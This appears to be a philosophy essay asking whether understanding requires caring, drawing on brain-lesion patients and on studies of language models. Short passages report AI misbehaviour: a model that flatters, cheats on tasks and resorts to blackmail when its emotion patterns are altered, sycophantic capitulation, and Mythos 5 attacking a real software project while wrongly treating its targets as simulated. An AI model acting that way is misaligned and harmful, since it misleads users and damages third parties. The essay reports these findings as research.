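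Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013), in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, measured apathy more directly in one patient, KD, a 41-year-old man. After his strokes, he lost his job and didn't get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He left his music system in pieces after a move because he "couldn't be bothered". His IQ was normal. In one experiment he had to look as quickly as possible at targets on the left or right, and he was paid for being fast on only one side. Healthy people were 13 milliseconds faster on the rewarded side, but KD was only one millisecond faster. An hour after he took levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, the difference was 27 milliseconds. He later took another drug that acts on dopamine receptors, became more interested in what was going on around him, and found a job.

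KD had a normal IQ before treatment, so he could solve ordinary reasoning problems without the sensitivity to reward that the drugs restored. But he also followed the experimenters' instructions before treatment, so he still had aims.

### Pain that doesn't trouble anyone

A person with pain asymbolia can recognise a pain but doesn't seem to be troubled by it. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the first case in 1928, a woman who hardly reacted when they pricked or pinched her and never tried to get away. According to *Pain asymbolia*, a German review, Schilder had recorded eleven cases by 1930. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the total number of cases at about 30. The first patient also had sensory aphasia, which makes it hard to understand speech, so her case can't show that people can understand language normally without caring about their bodies.

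The best-known later study, by Marcelo Berthier and colleagues in 1988, examined six people who had recently had strokes. They could feel and identify painful stimuli, but they didn't pull away and had little or no appropriate emotional reaction. *Pain suffering and the self* quotes the study's report that they also didn't react to threatening gestures and that five of them ignored spoken threats. They seemed unable to learn to protect themselves and didn't appear worried by this.

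The traditional explanation is that the damage disconnects the brain areas that register pain from those that make it unpleasant. Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argues that the patients have instead lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity. Their pain may be normal, but they no longer care about the body it warns them about. This explains their indifference to threats well, because a threat such as a raised fist isn't yet painful. A defender of the traditional explanation would have to say that the same damage also interferes with fear. Some philosophers combine the two views and think that pain stops being unpleasant because the patient has stopped caring about her body.

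Frédérique de Vignemont offers several counterexamples to the connection between pain and bodily care. Klein (2017), in *Pain, care, and the body*, replies that they have little force once the connection is properly understood. Doubts about the brain evidence are harder to answer. Feinstein and colleagues, in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, point out that no later study has reproduced Berthier's finding of asymbolia after damage to the insula, a region folded deep inside the cortex. Many of Berthier's six patients also had damage in neighbouring areas, and the patient in Feinstein's own study still found pain distressing despite much more extensive damage. This counts mainly against the idea that insula damage causes asymbolia, but it also leaves philosophers relying heavily on six people whom doctors examined soon after a stroke.

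If Klein is right, somebody can recognise that a pin is hurting her without caring about the part of her that it hurts, so thinking about a thing doesn't require caring about it. Her failure to protect herself may mean that she doesn't grasp why pain matters, as Joan's lodger may not grasp why the fox matters, but she still knows that she is in pain. Enactivists can accept this, because a burn is bad for her whether or not she minds it. She might also still care a great deal about other things, such as her children.

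### Choosing from the wrong deck

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, can make people much worse at making decisions without lowering their intelligence. *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* describes patients with average intelligence and memory who neglect their long-term interests. Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues introduced the Iowa gambling task to measure this problem in a 1994 study that included six such patients.

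A player starts with $2,000 and takes 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Each card from deck A or B pays $100, and each card from deck C or D pays $50, but some cards also carry a penalty. Overall, the player loses $250 for every ten cards from A or B and gains $250 for every ten from C or D. Healthy players gradually move to C and D, but the patients went on preferring A and B.

The researchers also measured skin conductance. According to *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, people with ventromedial damage reacted to wins and losses but did not develop the reactions that healthy players have before they choose from a bad deck. Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis is that such bodily reactions guide people away from bad choices, often before they can explain why the choices are bad. In a 1997 study, three of six patients eventually worked out which decks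 were bad and still chose from them.

Those three patients seem to have understood the game without caring enough about the result, but there are other explanations. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* reviews criticisms of the hypothesis, including Tiago Maia and James McClelland's argument that healthy players may know which decks are better without relying on bodily hunches. It is also unclear whether emotions come before or after choices. Defenders reply that none of these objections refutes the hypothesis and that other kinds of evidence support it.

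The order of the cards may explain why people with ventromedial damage do poorly on the Iowa Gambling Task. In the payoffs listed in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, deck B pays $100 eight times before the ninth card brings a penalty of $1,250. Players therefore learn that the deck is good and then have to change their minds. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the penalties came early, and people with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy players. This suggests that the patients' main problem was difficulty giving up a choice that had worked, rather than indifference to the future.

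The gambling task is therefore weak evidence about life without concern. The patients reacted to losing money, so losing apparently mattered to them in some way, and a person may have many reasons for choosing a deck they know is bad. A 1991 study by Jeffrey Saver and Damasio is more relevant, although it tested only one patient, known as EVR. He had made disastrous decisions since an operation for a brain tumour, and told Damasio that subjects which once moved him no longer did. Yet he performed normally or better when asked to think of solutions to social problems, predict the consequences of actions and reason about moral dilemmas.

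### The case no patient can provide

These patients make it hard to believe that caring has to accompany every thought. The bridge player and KD are the clearest examples, because they had little lasting interest in anything but could still reason well. This conclusion doesn't depend on the disputed explanations of asymbolia or the gambling task. But it applies only to caring as feeling or lasting commitment, since every patient who answered a question or played a card had some aim at the time.

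A defender can fall back on the weaker claim that a thinker must once have cared. The patients are no evidence against this, because they had all cared about many things before they fell ill. Similarly, a man who goes blind at fifty may still know what red looks like, but that doesn't show that someone blind from birth could know it. The defender still has to explain why knowing that a bus is late should depend on past caring in the way that knowing what red looks like depends on past sight. Past experience could supply a memory of a colour, but it is much less clear what past caring contributes to a belief about a bus, except by helping the person to learn about buses.

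The defender could also say that a thinker must belong to a kind of being that normally cares. The professor would then meet the condition no matter how indifferent he became, because human beings normally care.

To refute both claims, we would need a being that understood things but had never cared about anything and did not belong to a kind that cares. Chalmers's Vulcans come close, but they are imaginary. No human could meet both conditions, since every human belongs to a kind that cares. There is probably no human who has never cared, either. Babies want food and comfort long before they can talk, and a baby who wanted nothing would not feed, look at faces or try to copy words. If he survived and never learned to speak, we couldn't tell whether this was because understanding consists partly in caring or because he had no reason to learn.

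An adult who lost every trace of concern would pose a similar problem. Riveros and colleagues could only partly complete LD's first set of tests, four months after his overdose, because he had so little initiative. Someone with no motivation at all would presumably not answer any questions, even if he understood them all. If he did answer, a defender could say he must have wanted to.

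## Do current AI systems understand without caring?

A language model may come closer than any patient to being a thinker that has never cared about anything. Unlike a patient, it was never a baby who wanted food, and it doesn't belong to a kind of being that normally cares, yet it answers questions in fluent prose. It is an example of such a thinker only if it understands what it reads and lacks concern, and philosophers disagree about both.

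### Haugeland's stories today

In 1979 Haugeland expected a machine with no sense of itself to have trouble with ordinary stories. A current model that translates his story about the white rat into German will normally render "sheepishly" as *verlegen*, meaning embarrassed or bashful, and can explain why the incident is funny. It might have learned this from discussions of Haugeland's essay, but models can also handle newly invented stories. For example, if a man in such a story gives a wedding speech with a dry-cleaning ticket pinned to his back, a model can explain why he later refuses to watch the video.

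In 2025 the psychologist Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models five standard tests of emotional intelligence. A typical question describes a man whose colleague has stolen his idea and is enjoying the praise, and asks which of several reactions would be most effective. The models answered 81 per cent of the questions correctly on average, compared with 56 per cent for people in the tests' original studies. The right answers depend partly on what experts or most people think, so a model could do well by knowing the usual views about such situations. But knowing them well enough to apply them to a particular case is much of what Haugeland thought a machine couldn't do.

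GPT-4, an earlier model, had some trouble with tactless remarks in tests that James Strachan and colleagues reported in 2024. In one story, a guest calls some curtains horrible, not knowing that her friend has just bought them. GPT-4 could tell that such remarks were hurtful, but it often wouldn't say whether the speaker knew the relevant fact, because the story didn't state this. When the researchers asked whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not, it answered correctly. It could work out what had gone wrong between the friends, but was apparently too cautious to commit to an answer.

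Lemelin thinks Haugeland's point applies even more strongly to systems that pass his tests. If caring is part of understanding, the point never depended on predicting what machines would be able to do.

This defence is consistent, but it gives up the evidence that made the 1979 essay persuasive. If a system without a sense of self chooses the right German word, the story of the rat no longer supports Haugeland, and his defenders have to rely on other arguments, such as his later one about commitment to getting objects right.

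### What researchers have found inside models

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that research on what happens inside language models has made a common sceptical view very hard to maintain. Sceptics often say that a model only tracks which words tend to follow which. That would make it a more flexible version of Block's imaginary machine, which stores a sensible reply to everything anyone could type. Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to consist in grasping connections, and distinguish three tiers of it.

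The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, which connects different descriptions of the same thing. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues found a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. Its strongest responses were all to that bridge, so it wasn't simply a pattern for bridges or landmarks. When the researchers fixed the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model wrote that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern therefore influences what the model writes, as a concept should.

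At the second tier, a model connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes in a situation. Othello-GPT's internal states that track the board seem to be an example. The highest tier is principled understanding, in which one rule replaces many memorised facts. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues described a small network they had trained to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 plus 20 makes 7, using 30 per cent of the possible sums. At first it memorised those and failed on the others, but after much more training it got the others right too. When they examined it, they found it was treating the numbers as angles and adding them by rotation.

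The network found a general method for these sums even though nothing was at stake for it, which makes it harder to believe that following the standards of arithmetic requires having a good. But Beckmann and Queloz assume from the start that understanding consists in grasping connections, which Lemelin would reject. They also stress that models combine these mechanisms with cruder ones, including memorised text and shallow rules of thumb. So even by their standard, a correct answer doesn't by itself show whether a model understood the question.

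### Beliefs, goals and new names

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that knowing which concepts are active in a system isn't enough to explain what it does. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either. A system that represents banks as often refusing loans to a certain group may believe that they do, or may have this as a goal. Chalmers therefore expects people to explain AI systems by their propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and desires.

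Since many people doubt that AI systems have minds, Chalmers uses a broader notion of "generalized" attitudes, which may not require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat can represent that the room is at 60 degrees and have the goal of reaching 70. Researchers can therefore look for a model's goals without first deciding whether it has a mind. But finding such goals wouldn't show that the model wants anything in the sense that Haugeland or Helm would recognise.

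Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, offer evidence that models have something closer to ordinary beliefs and intentions. They first defend the idea that a model is like a library, which only passes on what people have written. On this view, even a new sentence can get its meaning from the human texts the model was trained on. New names are harder to explain this way, because no earlier text uses them for the thing being named. For example, a model planning a garden for Joan might call one of the beds "the Saddle" and later advise her not to plant beans in the Saddle.

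The simplest explanation is that the model intended to name the bed and remembers the name it gave it. If Dennett is right that a system has beliefs and desires when attributing them explains its behaviour well, cases like this are evidence that models have them. The intentions may be as slight as those Hattiangadi and Schoubye require for meaningful speech. The new name gives no reason to think that the model cares what happens to Joan's beans.

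### Arguing from what models lack

Cappelen and Dever (2025) go much further in *Going Whole Hog*, arguing that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They start from everyday observations, for example that ChatGPT understands us when we ask for the capital of France. Understanding a question is connected with believing, wanting and acting, so they infer that ChatGPT also believes, wants and acts. Sceptics usually reply that it lacks something a mind needs, such as a body, a capacity for pleasure, or a life that can go well or badly. Cappelen and Dever call these exchanges "games of lack". A defender of AI minds can deny that minds need the feature or that ChatGPT lacks it.

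When the missing feature is caring, these three claims can't all be true:

1. The model understands what people ask it.
2. Understanding requires caring.
3. The model doesn't care about anything.

Lemelin rejects the first claim, and many functionalists reject the second. Cappelen and Dever also allow that someone who was sure of the first two claims could instead conclude that the model must care.

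Critics often attack the first claim by pointing to odd mistakes. Cappelen and Dever reply that small children also invent things, give irrelevant answers and cry over imaginary friends, but nobody doubts that they have minds. This is a good reply, but relying on everyday observation is riskier. Users naturally say that a model was sorry for a mistake or pleased to help. If observation establishes that the model understands, it seems to establish that it feels remorse too. Cappelen and Dever could answer that a correct reply is better evidence of understanding than an apology is of remorse. That seems right, but it requires an account of what understanding and remorse involve, which is what the two sides disagree about.

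### An empty glove

Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, deny that models understand or feel, without relying on Searle's distinction between symbols and meaning. They asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, whether it had had any strange experiences during the Covid pandemic, and it reported feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. They explain such answers by the patterns in human language. People speak largely in familiar phrases, which guide what they say much as a glove guides a hand's movements. A model rearranges these phrases statistically, like a glove moving with no hand inside.

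In 2022 a Google engineer became convinced that the company's model LaMDA was sentient after it wrote that it had a very deep fear of being turned off. A system trained on human writing could easily produce such a statement without fearing anything, because many stories include a machine that is afraid of being switched off. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, for example, the computer HAL pleads with an astronaut who is disconnecting it and says that it is afraid. This is a strong reason not to accept a model's claims about its feelings without other evidence.

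The argument works less well against understanding. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar mention Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In almost every case, it had no human guidance after an initial instruction to look for them. Durt and his colleagues could say that it recombined patterns from flaws that people had already described. But a human expert also relies on flaws she has seen before, and nobody takes this to show that she doesn't understand the program. Durt and his colleagues would have to say what else she has that matters. If it is conscious experience, their argument is closer to Searle's than to Haugeland's.

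### Aims and a good of one's own

Models may also have more concern than the argument so far has assumed. A model that keeps revising a program until it passes its tests is at least goal-directed. List (2025) proposes in *Can AI systems have free will?* that we treat an AI system as an intentional agent if we have good explanatory reasons to. Such behaviour is hard to explain without mentioning a goal.

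The goal usually comes from a user, but models also seem to have preferences that no user gave them. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, then checked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. Random choices would form cycles in a quarter of sets, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cyclic.

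These choices are clearly not random, but they needn't express anything the model wants. An actor who answered such questions as King Lear would also avoid cyclical preferences. A better test is whether the preferences persist in other settings and affect what the model does when nobody asks about them. Zare's *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Grgur Kovač and colleagues, which found that models' rankings of values became less stable as conversations grew longer. People's priorities shift too, but someone whose values changed noticeably during an afternoon's conversation would seem not to hold them very firmly.

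In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that things may already go well or badly for some AI systems. They discuss "language agents", which combine a language model with files that record the agent's observations, plans and goals. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues put such agents in a simulated village called Smallville. One had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, so it invited every resident and asked what they would like to do there. On Stalnaker's account of desire, the agent wanted the party to happen. If satisfying someone's desires makes their life go better, a successful party was good for the agent even if it felt nothing.

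Both theories have serious defenders, but they have the strange implication that an empty room would have been good for the agent if a programmer had typed that it wanted one. People also acquire many of their desires from others, but a starving child is badly off whatever anyone has taught her to want. Zare suggests that the difference may be that a system can ignore or overwrite the sentence "the battery is low", but it can't ignore an empty battery. Robots that have to regulate their own vulnerable bodies would therefore have a stronger claim to a good of their own than the party planner in Smallville.

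### Emotions without a character

Zare's strongest evidence for something like emotion comes from a 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues. They found internal patterns for emotion concepts, and related emotions had similar patterns. The main differences between the patterns corresponded roughly to how pleasant and how intense the emotions are, as in many psychological theories of human emotion. Altering these patterns made the model more or less likely to flatter users, cheat on tasks, and resort to blackmail in tests. The researchers call such states "functional emotions" and don't claim that the model feels them.

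This counts against the idea that a model's emotional language is merely superficial. But a novelist's idea of jealousy also affects what she writes, even when she isn't jealous. Zare similarly notes that a model may represent fear because a character or a user is afraid. The fear would be the model's own only if it depended on what happens to the model and couldn't be fully explained by human writing about fear.

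Zare distinguishes three levels. Current models are at the first, where representations of emotions affect behaviour. At the second, a system also regulates conditions it needs to keep working. The third adds a continuing history and a sense of which events and values are the system's own. Only a system at this level can have an emotional character. A current model can write a warm letter of thanks, but it generally won't remember the favour next month and feel bound to repay it, as a grateful person would. Shame requires even more than gratitude, since an ashamed person sees a past act as his own and fears for his future standing.

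These are good reasons to deny that models have lasting shame, but they don't show that a model can't understand the word "shame". A man with severe amnesia, for example, may forget every favour within minutes and still know what gratitude is.

Caring as commitment is easier to test for. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues asked several AI assistants a question, then said they didn't think the answer was right. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake 98 per cent of the time. This behaviour is more like that of Haugeland's thermometers, which do nothing to resolve conflicting readings, than that of his scientists. Developers have since trained models to stick to their answers more often.

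Zare would probably not count such firmness as commitment. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a model's character traits by adjusting its internal activity, and Zare takes this to show that the traits are settings rather than commitments. But doctors can do something similar to people. KD, the apathetic patient who found a job after taking a drug that acts on dopamine receptors, surely wanted the job himself. The more serious problem is that models may have no way to keep a commitment from one conversation to the next unless someone supplies a memory.

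The same problem affects concern for the good life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that today's agents can have a conception of the good. They point out that a person holds one over a whole life, and they think a future system would probably have one only if developers deliberately designed it to. A model can already discuss whether a retired teacher wasted her life, apparently without any view about how its own existence should go. If it understands the discussion, that counts against the view that understanding requires the strongest grade of concern.

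### Reading minds

The evidence for mindreading is stronger than the evidence for caring. In 2024, Michal Kosinski tested models with 40 false-belief tasks written for the study. A typical story describes a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and a woman who reads the label but can't see inside. To rule out lucky guesses, each task also included versions in which the woman's belief was true or the popcorn and chocolate were swapped. A model passed a task only if it got all eight versions right. GPT-4 passed 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children.

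Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to the story could mislead an earlier model. When he made the bag transparent, the model still said the woman would believe the label. Children sometimes make strange mistakes too, but this one suggests the model was relying on familiarity with the standard story.

A model can also identify what someone believes without using that information to predict what they will do. In a 2024 study by Yuling Gu and colleagues, models read short stories, including one about a shopper who picks up a sealed tin of mouldy crisps. GPT-4o could usually tell that the shopper didn't know about the mould, but it predicted people's actions correctly only 49.5 per cent of the time. This rose to 93.5 per cent when it was reminded of its earlier answer and instructed to reason step by step, so it had the information but didn't always use it without prompting. *Assessing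 mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) cites several other studies that similarly try to improve models' results by prompting them to take a character's perspective first.

Something similar may happen when a model acts. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) examines a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the institute found the model kept attacking even when told its target was a real person unrelated to the test, although it often acknowledged, when asked, that this could cause harm.

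*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It may therefore differ from a con artist, who knows what his victim will suffer and carries on. It may have had the right information and failed to use it, like GPT-4o with the mouldy crisps, or it may have found a convenient excuse, as people do. Either way, its answers about harm were a poor guide to its actions. This mismatch doesn't show that it misunderstood the word "harmful", since people who understand the word well also do harm.

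### Understanding without concern, or no full understanding?

All this may mean that models understand a great deal and care about very little, or that they don't fully understand because they don't care. Which reading is more plausible depends largely on the kind of understanding at issue. If Joan asks a model to translate her note about the fox, explain why the fox came and suggest a lid for the bin, it can do all three, and it can do the same for notes it has never seen. Following the note seems to require nothing more. The second reading is more plausible for grasping why the fox matters, which even Joan's lodger may not do.

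The first reading needs a qualification because models do have aims, so they are not counterexamples to the claim, made by some functionalists, that every believer must want something. They are better evidence against the claim that understanding requires feelings, lasting commitments or a view about one's life. This evidence is not conclusive either, since nobody has shown that models feel nothing.

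A defender of the second reading can also say that models get their understanding from people, but this reply gives up the claim that each thinker must care. Human writing is full of love, resentment and worry, and a model that learned from it may depend on concern that it doesn't share. This is surely part of why models are so good at explaining embarrassment. But if other people's concern is enough, a being can understand without caring about anything itself.

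Some of what a model represents also probably doesn't depend on borrowed concern. One version of Othello-GPT learned from games that a computer generated by choosing legal moves at random. No player in those games was trying to win, but the model still learned to track the board.
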